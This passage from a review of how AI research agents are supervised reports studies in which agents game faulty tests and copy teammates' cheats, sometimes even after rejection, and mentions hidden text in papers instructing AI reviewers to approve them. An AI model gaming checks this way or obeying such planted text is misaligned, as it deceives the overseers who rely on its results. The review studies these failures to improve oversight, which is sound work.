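AI reviewers are cheap enough to read every paper and its code, but Ding and colleagues cite several studies in which these reviewers overrated AI-written papers, rewarded confident overclaiming and marked down statements about risks. Models also tend to rate their own writing higher, apparently because they give higher marks to wording that is predictable to them. An agent that revises its paper to suit a reviewer based on the same model may raise its score without improving the science. A panel of different models reduces this bias, but models with similar training can miss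 the same errors. Text hidden in a paper can also instruct an AI reviewer to approve it.

Different AI reviewers can also apply different standards. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company grade 30 of the submissions to *Into the Unknown* for honesty, using the same criteria. It passed twice as many as the original judge did. The two judges agreed on which companies' agents did better, so the comparison between companies is more reliable than the overall failure rate.

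To be useful, a correct criticism also has to change the agent's work. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers raised many of the faults that experts later found, but the agents mostly responded with caveats.

### Trusting AI advice too much or too little

People who check an agent's work can accept wrong results (over-reliance) or reject right ones (under-reliance). In the formula, over-reliance lowers *d* and under-reliance lowers *s*, the chance that supervisors accept a right result. Ding and colleagues review experiments on both problems, but most of those experiments are about AI advice in general rather than research agents.

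In a large behavioural study by Naito and Shirado (2026), participants treated an AI as an authority that could predict what they would do. They limited their own choices and gave up guaranteed rewards, even after its predictions had failed. Ding and colleagues suggest that a scientist might defer to a capable agent's view of a problem in the same way. That is plausible, but the study is only indirect evidence for it because the participants were not checking anyone's work.

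In a 2023 study by He and colleagues, people who overestimated their own skill relied on AI too little. Efforts to correct how much people trust AI have had mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues found that the AI's explanations helped people tell good advice from bad only under some conditions. In another experiment, a debugging exercise that exposed a model's weaknesses made people trust it less overall but did not make them better at recognising its errors. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical could have the same effect, leading them to reject good results along with bad ones.

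A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Later results depend on how the two divide the work. In a large 2025 study by Straitouri and colleagues, an AI narrowed the options and a person chose among those left, and together they did better than either alone. In the reproducibility experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, teams with an AI assistant found fewer major errors than teams without one.

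In Queen and colleagues' study, reviewers found more errors with an audit agent than without one. But the study didn't test the agent alone on the same paper, so it is unclear how much the human reviewers added.

Ding and colleagues also point out that a record of approvals does not show whether the supervisor examined anything. A laboratory could find out as these studies did, by planting a few known errors in an agent's work and counting how many its supervisors catch.

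### When agents copy a rejected cheat

When agents share their work, a rejected result can affect what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The design and analysis of each experiment were fixed in advance.

Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

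Agents working in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled with whether the automatic tests had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat made other agents less likely to cheat, but many still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all labelled "rejected", and 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. According to the paper's abstract, rejection offers "little protection". "Partial protection" would be fairer, since 34% is far below 94%, though it is still about five times the rate for agents working alone.

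Vaid's two explanations are that agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and that they also see a method that works in the record. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method, which is especially tempting when every honest solution has failed.

This matters most when the reviewer is imperfect. A reviewer that catches 171 of 172 cheats will keep nearly all of them out of the accepted work, so the main harm is wasted effort. But with a reviewer that catches 80% of cheats and accepts all honest work, about 1% of accepted results will be cheats if 6% of agents cheat. That share rises to about 9% if seeing rejected cheats raises the proportion of agents that cheat to 34%.

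A rule that relies on rejection therefore also needs to specify what happens to the rejected work. Many projects keep a shared log of failed attempts, as Nguyen's did, so that later sessions do not repeat them. This is useful for honest failures, but a logged cheat can show later sessions how to cheat. The obvious remedy is to remove the code and record only that the approach broke a rule. Vaid suggests testing removal but did not test it.

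Warnings from an honest agent did reduce cheating in the experiments. When the cheat in the record had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after one warning. It is therefore better to catch a cheat before accepting it than to reverse the decision later.

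Starting a new session also helped. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with a 32% cheating rate among agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so changing the model prevented cheating that rejection had not prevented. The difference may come more from training in following rules than from greater capability. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

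Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with no honest way to pass, whereas research tasks usually have one. The spread of cheating was also limited. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

### Which protections have evidence behind them

The table separates protocol features whose effects researchers have measured from those they have only recommended. The last two measured features reduce cheating but do not help a reviewer detect it.

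| Feature | Evidence | Main limit or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an auditor the logs and code | Measured: more faults caught and fewer false alarms | The auditors were AI models |
| Reading the code as well as rerunning it | Measured: ReAgent's reading stage found seven of the eight mismatches that rerunning missed | All the projects came from one system |
| Checking a list of claims one by one | Partly measured: ReAgent does this and beat Codex | ReAgent differs from Codex in other ways too |
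| Giving human reviewers an audit agent and the full log | Measured: 3.5 planted errors found instead of 0.25 | Eight reviewers, and most errors missed |
| Warning other agents before a cheat is accepted | Measured: much less copying | Programming tasks only |
| Starting a new session after exposure to a cheat | Measured: much less cheating on the next problem | Programming tasks only |
| Hidden tests before any work is marked as accepted | Recommended by Vaid | No test of whether this stops the spread |
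| Requiring authors to submit logs and code | Recommended by Luo and colleagues | No test of whether conference reviewers would use them |
| Deliberate pauses that make reviewers think before approving | Recommended in work that Ding and colleagues cite | No detection rates for research agents |
| Calling in a person after several sessions without progress | Recommended by Nguyen | The estimated saving comes from one project |

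Most of the measured effects come from giving reviewers better access to what the agent did. These studies therefore support keeping better records and using better procedures to check them. They can't show how much a supervisor's expertise adds, because none of them compared experts in a subject with reviewers from outside it.

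## Interviews, audits and laboratory practice

AI auditors catch more faults when they can see an agent's logs and code, but this helps only if laboratories keep those records and someone uses them. There is much less evidence about how laboratories supervise agents from day to day, and most of it comes from interviews, written rules and companies' accounts of their own work.

### What scientists want to check

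*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, is based on interviews with 17 US scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many wanted to hand over slow work, such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. Several already checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about small errors in confident answers, and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured idea.

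Checking citations helps with the first worry but not the second, because a study the agent left out has no citation to check. Ai2 therefore argues that scientists should also be able to see what the agent left out, which data it opened and whether it followed the method they asked for.

Ai2 sorts the scientists' concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A more capable model would probably give more accurate answers, but a laboratory would still need rules on who may see confidential data and who is responsible for mistakes.

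The scientists disagreed about which tasks to keep for themselves. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about using AI to review other people's unpublished work, which is confidential.

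Career stage also mattered. Automating a familiar procedure may save an experienced scientist time, but a trainee may learn from doing it by hand. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their AI use while learning skills they would teach to future students. A single list of permitted tasks would therefore suit few laboratories.

The interviewees came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, and they discussed agents they expected to use as well as tools they already had. The study, which Ai2 calls exploratory, is good evidence of the range of concerns but not of how common each one is. It also did not measure how well these scientists check agents' work. In the study by Queen and colleagues, even reviewers with an audit agent missed most of the planted errors.

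Ai2 suggests turning some of the concerns into tests. One would check whether an agent reviewing the literature overlooks contradictory evidence, and another whether a coding agent opens files without permission. Ai2 has not yet developed these tests with scientists.

### Rules in individual laboratories

Some laboratories have written their own rules for using AI, and the head of a neuroscience laboratory describes one set in The Transmitter. The first principle is that members do by hand the tasks that build core intellectual skills, including developing questions, building models and writing arguments. The article cites an Anthropic study in which developers who used AI while learning to code did worse on later tests of learning and comprehension.

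Rules like this could affect supervision years later. If a scientist's expertise helps catch an agent's errors, laboratories need a way to keep training experts. A protocol that saves time now by giving agents all the routine work could leave fewer people able to check it.

Other rules control what an agent may do. Visiting scientists at European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany, often need help with its computing system. *From Overload to Insights* (Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype assistant that wrote analysis code for them. Some of the code did not run because it called the facility's software incorrectly. The researchers decided that the next version should ask a person before running code on the shared computing cluster.

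That checkpoint protects the cluster from risky actions. It may be less effective at catching scientific errors, since a person can confirm that a program is safe to run without knowing whether its analysis is right. Staff also warned that the assistant could add to their work if visitors started asking them to fix its code, so the checking may fall to staff rather than to the person using the agent.

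In R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, says that drug companies are converging on a firm rule that a person must look at a model's output before it goes to a regulator. The companies use models to draft reports, not to produce the final version. The article describes policy and gives no figures on how often reviewers change a draft or what they miss.

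For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie spoke to researchers with early access to Anthropic's research assistant. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute used it to write literature reviews and liked that it recorded where each fact came from. It still made occasional mistakes, so his team had to check the reviews carefully. Early testers also asked for a "replication" button that would make the assistant review its own output sceptically. That could catch careless errors, though a model may miss errors that come from its own misunderstandings.

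Expertise can also change what the agent produces. Ai2 tried its AutoDiscovery agent with researchers at Providence and found that some of its hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. The agent had a score for surprise but no good way to tell whether a surprising hypothesis was meaningful, which is a familiar problem. The system became much more useful once the researchers added their own knowledge, though Ai2 gives no measurements and is describing its own product.

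Some of that knowledge can go into files. Google DeepMind describes "agent skills", which are instructions, often in plain text, that tell an agent how to do a particular task. A laboratory can write down a method once and share it with others. This moves some of a supervisor's expertise into the scaffold, but only what the supervisor can put into words.

### What developers release

Ding and colleagues looked at what outsiders can inspect. They searched for work on research agents up to June 2026, screened 125 candidates and coded 24 runnable systems in detail. They worked from the full papers, including appendices, and any released code.

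| What the developers disclosed | Systems, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one point where a person takes part | 21 | 88% |
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How they selected the results | 16 | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |
| Any method for checking that results are new | 9 | 38% |

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that others can repeat them. An execution trace is a step-by-step record of what the system did. An outsider who has only the code may get a different result when running it, and then cannot tell whether the original result was luck.

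Among the 19 systems that only do AI or machine learning research, the share for seeds and traces was 42%. The low overall figure therefore does not come from including laboratory systems, which may have less to release.

The 88% in the top row of the table is a poor guide to how many systems have someone checking the results, because a person "takes part" even if they only choose the topic or supply a template. Of the ten systems in Ding and colleagues' main table, only two have a person approve each step.

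Nine systems used their results to decide what to do next. Seven of these followed an internal signal, such as a benchmark score. For another, the developers claimed a feedback loop but released no evidence of how it worked. Only CAMEO, a materials system that predates language-model agents, used an outside check to guide each step, choosing the next experiment from physical measurements. In the other systems, a flaw in the score could send the agent further in the wrong direction with each step.

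Few systems checked novelty, which is also hard to judge. Ding and colleagues cite experiments by Si and colleagues in which experts rated an agent's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. When researchers later carried out ideas from both groups, those rated highly novel did not hold up.

These rates depend on how one person read the papers. A second coder independently classified ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released material, 60% for selection of results, 60% for novelty checks and 50% for level of autonomy. The main finding, that developers release code more often than seeds or traces, therefore seems more reliable than the finding about feedback loops.

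Even the 90% is hard to interpret, because the second coder read only abstracts, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge rarely mention released code or traces. They also did not run the code, so some of the 20 systems they count as releasing it may not work. All of the systems have developers who published a paper about them, and laboratories may use these systems quite differently or not at all.

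### A six-level scale for AI-assisted results

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) proposes the PROOF Ladder, a scale for numerical work that AI agents helped to produce. It would give outsiders more to inspect. PROOF stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What the researchers do | What is still missing |
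|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Track every version of the files, pass tests that cover nearly all the code, and verify the results themselves | Outsiders cannot see the project |
| 2. Published | Release the data and declare how they used and controlled AI | Instructions for repeating the work exactly |
| 3. Reproducible | Publish those instructions and confirm that they have repeated the work themselves | A public history of what the AI did |
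| 4. Traceable | Publish the raw data, the history of every file, all the prompts and a log of what people did without AI | A second analysis with a different agent |
| 5. Regenerated | Build a new analysis with a different agent and get results within ranges published in advance | Confirmation by other researchers |
| 6. Attested | Have independent researchers regenerate the results with several agents and confirm this publicly | Proof that the conclusions are true |

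Researchers have to plan for the higher levels from the start. They cannot reach Level 4 without the prompts, and both Nguyen's cosmology project and Barnes's own software project lost such records. For Level 5, they must state in the original publication how far a new result may differ from the old one. Otherwise they could decide what counts as agreement after seeing the new result.

Barnes built a program called vaibify to take projects up to Level 3. It keeps agents in a sealed-off part of the computer and regularly checks whether files have changed. For example, if a researcher has approved step 8 of an analysis, which uses data from step 2, and an agent then rewrites step 2, the program warns the researcher that step 8 no longer counts as verified.

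Barnes also recommends testing the tests. An agent or a researcher deliberately breaks the code, for example by replacing a "less than" sign with a "greater than" sign, and checks that at least one test fails. If every test still passes, the tests were not checking that part of the program. Barnes tested vaibify with more than 3,000 of these changes and reports that they regularly exposed errors the other tests had missed. This could help when agents write tests that are too weak to find the agents' own mistakes.

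Barnes makes clear that the ladder measures how well researchers controlled the AI, not how accurate the results are. Several agents could still introduce the same bug at Level 6. A program containing the tuned value of 0.27 from Nguyen's project, for example, would give the same output every time, so it could reach Level 3. At Level 4, the public record would show the agent adding the number, but somebody would have to read the record and question it. Even Level 5 might not expose the problem unless the comparison covered other cases, because a correct program by another agent would probably give similar results for the cosmology that Nguyen's agent had tuned to.

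Barnes describes these ideas as "proposals at best or assertions at worst". The paper follows one simple project, a calculation of when waste heat from AI data centres would make Earth uninhabitable, up to Level 3. This example shows that the procedure can work, but it does not test whether projects at higher levels contain fewer errors. Barnes also leaves open whether checking an agent's analysis takes more effort than doing the analysis without AI.

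### A permanent record shared by agents

The PROOF Ladder applies to one project at a time. Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, proposes a shared record for a laboratory, project or company where many agents build on each other's work.

An agent publishes each dataset, analysis or argument to the record under its own name, with a timestamp. Nobody can change an entry afterwards. To correct one, the agent publishes a new entry and explains how it replaces the old one, which stays in the record.

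An agent that argues for a hypothesis has to state one main claim and its scope. It can divide a complicated claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence and assumptions. It then gives its verdict, its reasoning and the decision the argument is meant to inform. Anyone who uses the argument later can see whether it was meant to justify a cheap follow-up experiment or something riskier, such as a clinical recommendation.

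Agents can cite evidence as specific as a single cell in a table. They can cite something as evidence only if whoever published it declared it to be evidence. This prevents an agent from treating a passing remark in a paper's introduction as one of the paper's findings.

The software checks that the required fields are filled in, but not whether the content is any good. Pratt thinks that having to fill in a field called "scope" makes an agent think about scope. That may be true, but an agent can also write something plausible without much thought, so people or other agents still have to judge the argument.

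Pratt provides working software and illustrates it with a synthetic record that agents generated, but does not claim that the biology in these examples is accurate. The examples show what such a record looks like but do not test whether it helps anyone catch errors. Queen and colleagues offer some indirect support for the idea that it does, as they found that weaker models could audit well-organised records almost as well as a strong model could.

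A permanent record could also spread cheating. Some agents in Vaid's experiments copied rejected cheats from a shared record, and in Symposium a cheat would stay in the record for every later agent to read. A community could keep the full history for human auditors and show agents an edited version, although agents would then lose some of the benefit of inspecting earlier work.

### What AI companies require and what they measure

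AI companies use agents for their own research and have published some information about how they supervise them. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on one of its models, covers this subject. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the report states that AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code and that a person checks every change before release. The share of changes that people handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. A person still had to steer or contribute to the other 88% or so.

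The 88% figure measures how often agents needed help, which depends largely on what they can do. Policy requires every change to be checked, but the figure does not show how carefully people reviewed the finished code or how many errors they found. It also covers changes to software, and a program can work perfectly while the experiment it runs is badly designed. According to the report, people remain central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training has gone wrong.

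Google has announced similar policies elsewhere. In April, it said that human developers review the code its AI generates (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*). Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has promised to keep human oversight as models do more to develop their successors.

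In Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, Google's chief executive also cites a one-third fall in rollbacks, where developers restore an earlier version of a program after something goes wrong. This suggests that fewer serious bugs are getting through, but the reason could be better models, tests or reviewers.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing it. An automated reviewer, also Claude, reads each proposed change first. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

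Those bugs had all got past the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement, though about two thirds would still have got through. The figure also doesn't count false alarms, and it covers only bugs that caused an incident, not less noticeable errors that could spoil a research result.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. The rate would rise if Claude's work improved, but it could also rise if people checked the work less closely and the judge missed the same errors. The large rise probably reflects greater capability, but a fall in corrections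 alone does not show that less supervision is safe.

Anthropic describes a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000.

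However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic uses in its products. The agents may have followed the scoring rules exactly, but the method was less useful than one would expect from its score. People discovered this by trying the method on models of that size, and reviewing the agents' code would not have revealed it.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's Lean proof of the local smoothing conjecture without relying on the company's own review, but the proof doesn't show how carefully OpenAI reviews agents' research in fields without a proof checker.

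## How an experiment could compare supervision design with model capability

No published experiment seems to have varied both the model and the human supervision on the same research tasks. Zhu and colleagues came closest. Their agents wrote research papers from four datasets, including UK Biobank's health records and a Qing-dynasty population register. The agents worked alone in 100 runs, and in another 100 a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. The supervised runs also used fixed code for the data and statistics, while the unsupervised agents wrote their own.

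Three experts, who were not told which version produced each paper, found at least one critical failure in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones. Another 80 runs, 20 per condition, separated the effects of the two changes. The table shows the failure rates.

| | Three human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

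On average, the checkpoints lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points and the fixed code lowered it by 30. Removing only the checkpoints raised the rate by 15 points, and removing only the fixed code raised it by 25. Removing both raised it by 50, which is 10 more than the sum of the two. The checkpoints and fixed code may reinforce each other, but the extra 10 points could easily be chance, since the margin of error is about 40 points.

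Zhu and colleagues stress that the failure rate fell without a change of model. Because every run used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the experiment could not show how much a better model would have helped. They also counted a person's refusal to publish a flawed paper as a success, but did not measure how much sound work the supervisors rejected.

Other experiments vary both the model and the scaffold. *YouRA* (2026) tested a research agent with three Claude models, removing one component at a time. Scores fell least with Sonnet 4.6, so a stronger model partly made up for the missing component. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5 by one task out of 15 in three of the scaffolds and by three tasks in the fourth. These tests are small, but their results are consistent with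 ARIA's finding that a scaffold's effect can depend on the model.

### Arms, tasks and outcomes

A fuller experiment could vary three factors, each at two levels, which gives eight arms.

| Factor | Lower level | Higher level | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An older model | A newer model in the same scaffold | A random draw for each task |
| Protocol | The supervisor reads the final report and accepts or rejects it | Automatic tests, full logs, a list of claims to check, a test of every tuned number, and a review after five sessions without progress | A random draw for each supervisor |
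| Expertise | A problem from another field | A problem from the supervisor's own field | A random draw for each task |

Two more arms, one for each model, would run without a supervisor to measure how often each model is right by itself.

Because a study can't assign expertise at random, it can instead randomize which problems people supervise. If cosmologists and chemists each supervise problems from both fields, everyone is an expert on half of them, and differences in general ability or care largely cancel out. Comparing experts with a separate group of non-experts can mislead because those differences remain. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed all the visible checks. Self-described beginners found and fixed 17% of these faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers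 57%. But the advanced group had only seven people, who may also have been more careful or motivated.

The protocol has to vary between supervisors, because someone who has learned to check every tuned number cannot forget it for the next task.

All arms should use the same tasks, because easier tasks in one arm could hide any effect of the protocol. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that task difficulty accounts for about 33% of the variation in agents' scores, compared with about 3% for the model. The programmers fixed 8% of the faults in one task and 75% in another.

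The organisers need to know the right answers, and the agents and supervisors must have no way to look them up. Unpublished results or simulated worlds with rules invented by the organisers would work. The organisers should also withhold feedback until the end. In the programming study, the share of faults fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed.

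The organisers should plant the same errors in some of each model's work to test whether supervisors are equally alert with both models. If supervisors catch the planted errors equally often but miss more of the newer model's own errors, those errors are probably harder to spot. The planted errors should not count towards the error rate among accepted results, because the organisers chose how many to add.

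Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information, so a study that plants only false statements may overestimate how many errors supervisors catch. Litvak did not measure false alarms. A full experiment would need to include plenty of sound work to measure them.

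Graders should assess every result, including the ones that supervisors rejected, without knowing the arm or the supervisor's decision. Removing labels may not hide the arm. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, only the supervised version could end with a refusal, so a grader who saw a refusal could identify the version. The organisers could put all results in the same format and ask graders at the end to guess the arm, to check whether it stayed hidden.

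People should do at least some of the grading. *Agon* (2026) cites a test in which AI reviewers gave AI-written manuscripts an average score of 7.73, while human experts gave them 6.01. The two groups nearly agreed on code quality and differed most on scientific rigour and writing.

The main outcome would be the error rate among accepted results. The study should also report the number of correct results that supervisors accepted, the share of correct results they rejected, the hours they worked and the total cost. The hours should include time spent watching an agent without intervening, which case reports often leave out.

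### Three kinds of help for a stuck agent

The eight arms would show whether expertise helps, but not what an expert contributes. Nguyen proposes testing three kinds of help separately: a generic prompt to reconsider, a concept from the field, and a pointer to the relevant code. In the cosmology project, the generic prompt apparently failed and the concept worked, but nobody tried the pointer alone.

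The prompt, as quoted in Nguyen's paper, suggested that "the current architecture may be the wrong frame" and named the part of the code to reconsider. The transcripts are lost, so the wording cannot be checked against them. If the quotation is accurate, the prompt was fairly specific and still failed.

To test the three kinds of help, researchers could save a stuck agent's files and notes, make many copies, and send each copy one randomly chosen message.

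| Message | Example from the cosmology project | What it would mean if this were enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | | The agent only needed more time |
| Generic prompt | Ask whether this design can work at all | A script could do this part of the supervisor's job |
| Pointer to code | Read the other branch of CLASS-PT | Better search software might do it |
| Domain concept | The damping depends on direction | Someone, or some software, has to supply knowledge of the subject |

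A fifth message, with a true but irrelevant fact about physics, would show whether an interruption helps regardless of its content. All the copies should have read the same code beforehand, as Nguyen recommends. The original agent had already mapped both branches of CLASS-PT, so a pointer might have given it little new information.

A hundred copies of one stuck agent would give a precise answer about one problem, so the study would need many different stuck agents.

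Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, ran a similar experiment outside research. They saved 129 moments at which an agent had just made a mistake in customer-service or app tasks, then had 12 models continue from them. Each model got no help, a notice that something was wrong, the location of the mistake, or guidance on repairing it. Across all models, the share of mistakes corrected was about 2% in each of the first three conditions and rose to 11% with repair guidance.

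The strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 24% of mistakes in telecom and banking tasks with no help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location and 42% with guidance. The other 11 models corrected none without guidance. A stronger model may therefore be able to use a vague hint that doesn't help a weaker one. If that is also true in research, Nguyen's generic prompt might work with a newer model, and the expert's concept would matter less.

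An engineering test suggests that such an experiment could be useful. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5 could recognise beam problems that asked for more than was physically possible. The model rejected 8 of 20 such problems when the prompt included a note but not the limit, and 19 of 20 when the prompt stated the limit. It rejected no valid problems in either case.

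### How many results it would take

Suppose a better protocol lowers the error rate among accepted results from 30% to 15%. The number of accepted results needed in each of two arms is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If supervisors accept 60% of the work, they have to review about 197 results per arm to accept 118.

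An experiment that varies all three factors can use each result in all three comparisons. If the effects were this large, 236 accepted results, or about 30 in each of the eight supervised arms, would be enough to test the average effect of each factor.

Testing whether the protocol helps one model more than the other takes a much larger sample than testing its average effect. Suppose the better protocol lowers the error rate by 22.5 points with the older model and 7.5 points with the newer one. The average effect is 15 points, and so is the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects. The estimate of the interaction has twice the standard error, so detecting it takes four times the sample, about 944 accepted results, or 118 in each of the eight arms.

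Interactions are often smaller than average effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) bases that figure on an interaction half as large as the average effect. Estimating an interaction of that size in this experiment would take about 3,800 accepted results.

The researchers should measure the interaction in odds as well as percentage points. In the earlier invented example, better supervision lowered the error rate from 26% to 12% with the weaker model and from 12% to 5% with the stronger one. The drop was 14 points for the weaker model and 7 for the stronger, which is an interaction in percentage points, but supervision divided the odds of an error by about 2.5 for both. A difference in the odds ratios would be more informative, because it could mean that the stronger model's errors are harder to catch. Detecting an interaction as large as the average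 effect takes about the same sample size in odds as in percentage points.

Results from the same supervisor also tend to be alike, since some supervisors are stricter than others. If each supervisor accepts 20 results and the correlation between those results is 0.05, the sample for comparing protocols has to grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The study then needs about 460 accepted results instead of 236, and 23 supervisors instead of 12. Differences between supervisors matter less for the interaction between protocol and model, because each supervisor works with both models, but they still matter if some supervisors benefit more than others from a better model.

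Collecting 944 accepted results would take about 48 supervisors if each contributed 20. Together they would review about 1,600 results, which would take about 1,600 hours at an hour per result. An hour may be too short, judging by the study by Queen and colleagues.

Existing studies are much smaller. Nguyen supervised one project, Kirgis and colleagues had experts grade two papers in their main test, and Liu and colleagues ran ten topics under each regime. With ten accepted results per arm, a study would have only about a 13% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 15%. Small studies can still show how an agent fails, which was the aim of the first two, but they cannot measure a moderate difference in error rates.

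Even 118 per arm may be too few for a new claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a false-positive rate of 0.5% instead of 5% for new findings about AI's effects, which would raise the number to about 200 per arm.

### Comparing one unit of each

Researchers have to decide how big a difference in models to compare with how big a difference in supervision protocols before an experiment with any sample size can show which factor matters more.

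Studies differ on whether the scaffold or the model affects performance more. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with each of two scaffolds in more than 25,000 runs. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that in one set of results, changing the scaffold moved scores about twice as much as changing the model. On one coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

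Both findings can be right. Ríos-García and colleagues compared models as far apart as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but gave both scaffolds the same tools. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents*, an earlier abstract about the same testing framework, reports that success depended heavily on how well the tools suited the task. Varying the tools would probably have increased the scaffold's share.

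An experiment could show that either supervision or model capability matters more, depending on which models the researchers compare. The model would probably seem more important if they compared the newest one with one from 2024 than if they compared it with its immediate predecessor.

An experiment could compare supervision and model capability at equal cost. Suppose the better model costs $40 more per task and a supervisor costs $80 an hour. A fair comparison would then give the older model an extra half hour of supervision per task. Testing several amounts of supervision would also show how many extra hours improve results as much as the better model does. The cost of supervision should include writing the protocol and training supervisors, spread over the projects that use them. The result would change with prices, but a laboratory choosing what to buy has to use current prices anyway.

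Computing time is another possible unit. *TasteVal* (2026) uses a "compute multiplier" to rate how well AI systems choose experiments, with the best human experts scoring 1. Researchers could try to rate protocols in a similar way, but they would have to measure errors separately, because a protocol that saves computing time may let more errors through.

### Models, experts and answer keys

Developers may update or retire a model during a study, so the researchers should keep each model's version fixed or use open models, which they can store themselves. The models will still be old by the time the results are published. Testing three generations instead of two could show whether the protocol's benefit shrinks with each generation, which would be better evidence about the next model than a single comparison.

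The study also needs experts as both supervisors and graders. Grading open-ended research takes experts days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied so few papers. At two days per paper, grading 944 papers would take one expert more than seven years of full-time work.

Problems with a known answer take much less work to grade, but automatic tests also tend to work best on them. An experiment that used only these problems could underestimate the value of expertise, which probably matters most when nobody knows the answer. A reasonable compromise is to run the main experiment on problems with known answers and have experts grade a small sample of open-ended problems in depth. The sample would be too small for a precise estimate, but it could reveal a large difference between the two kinds of problem.

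### Cheaper partial designs

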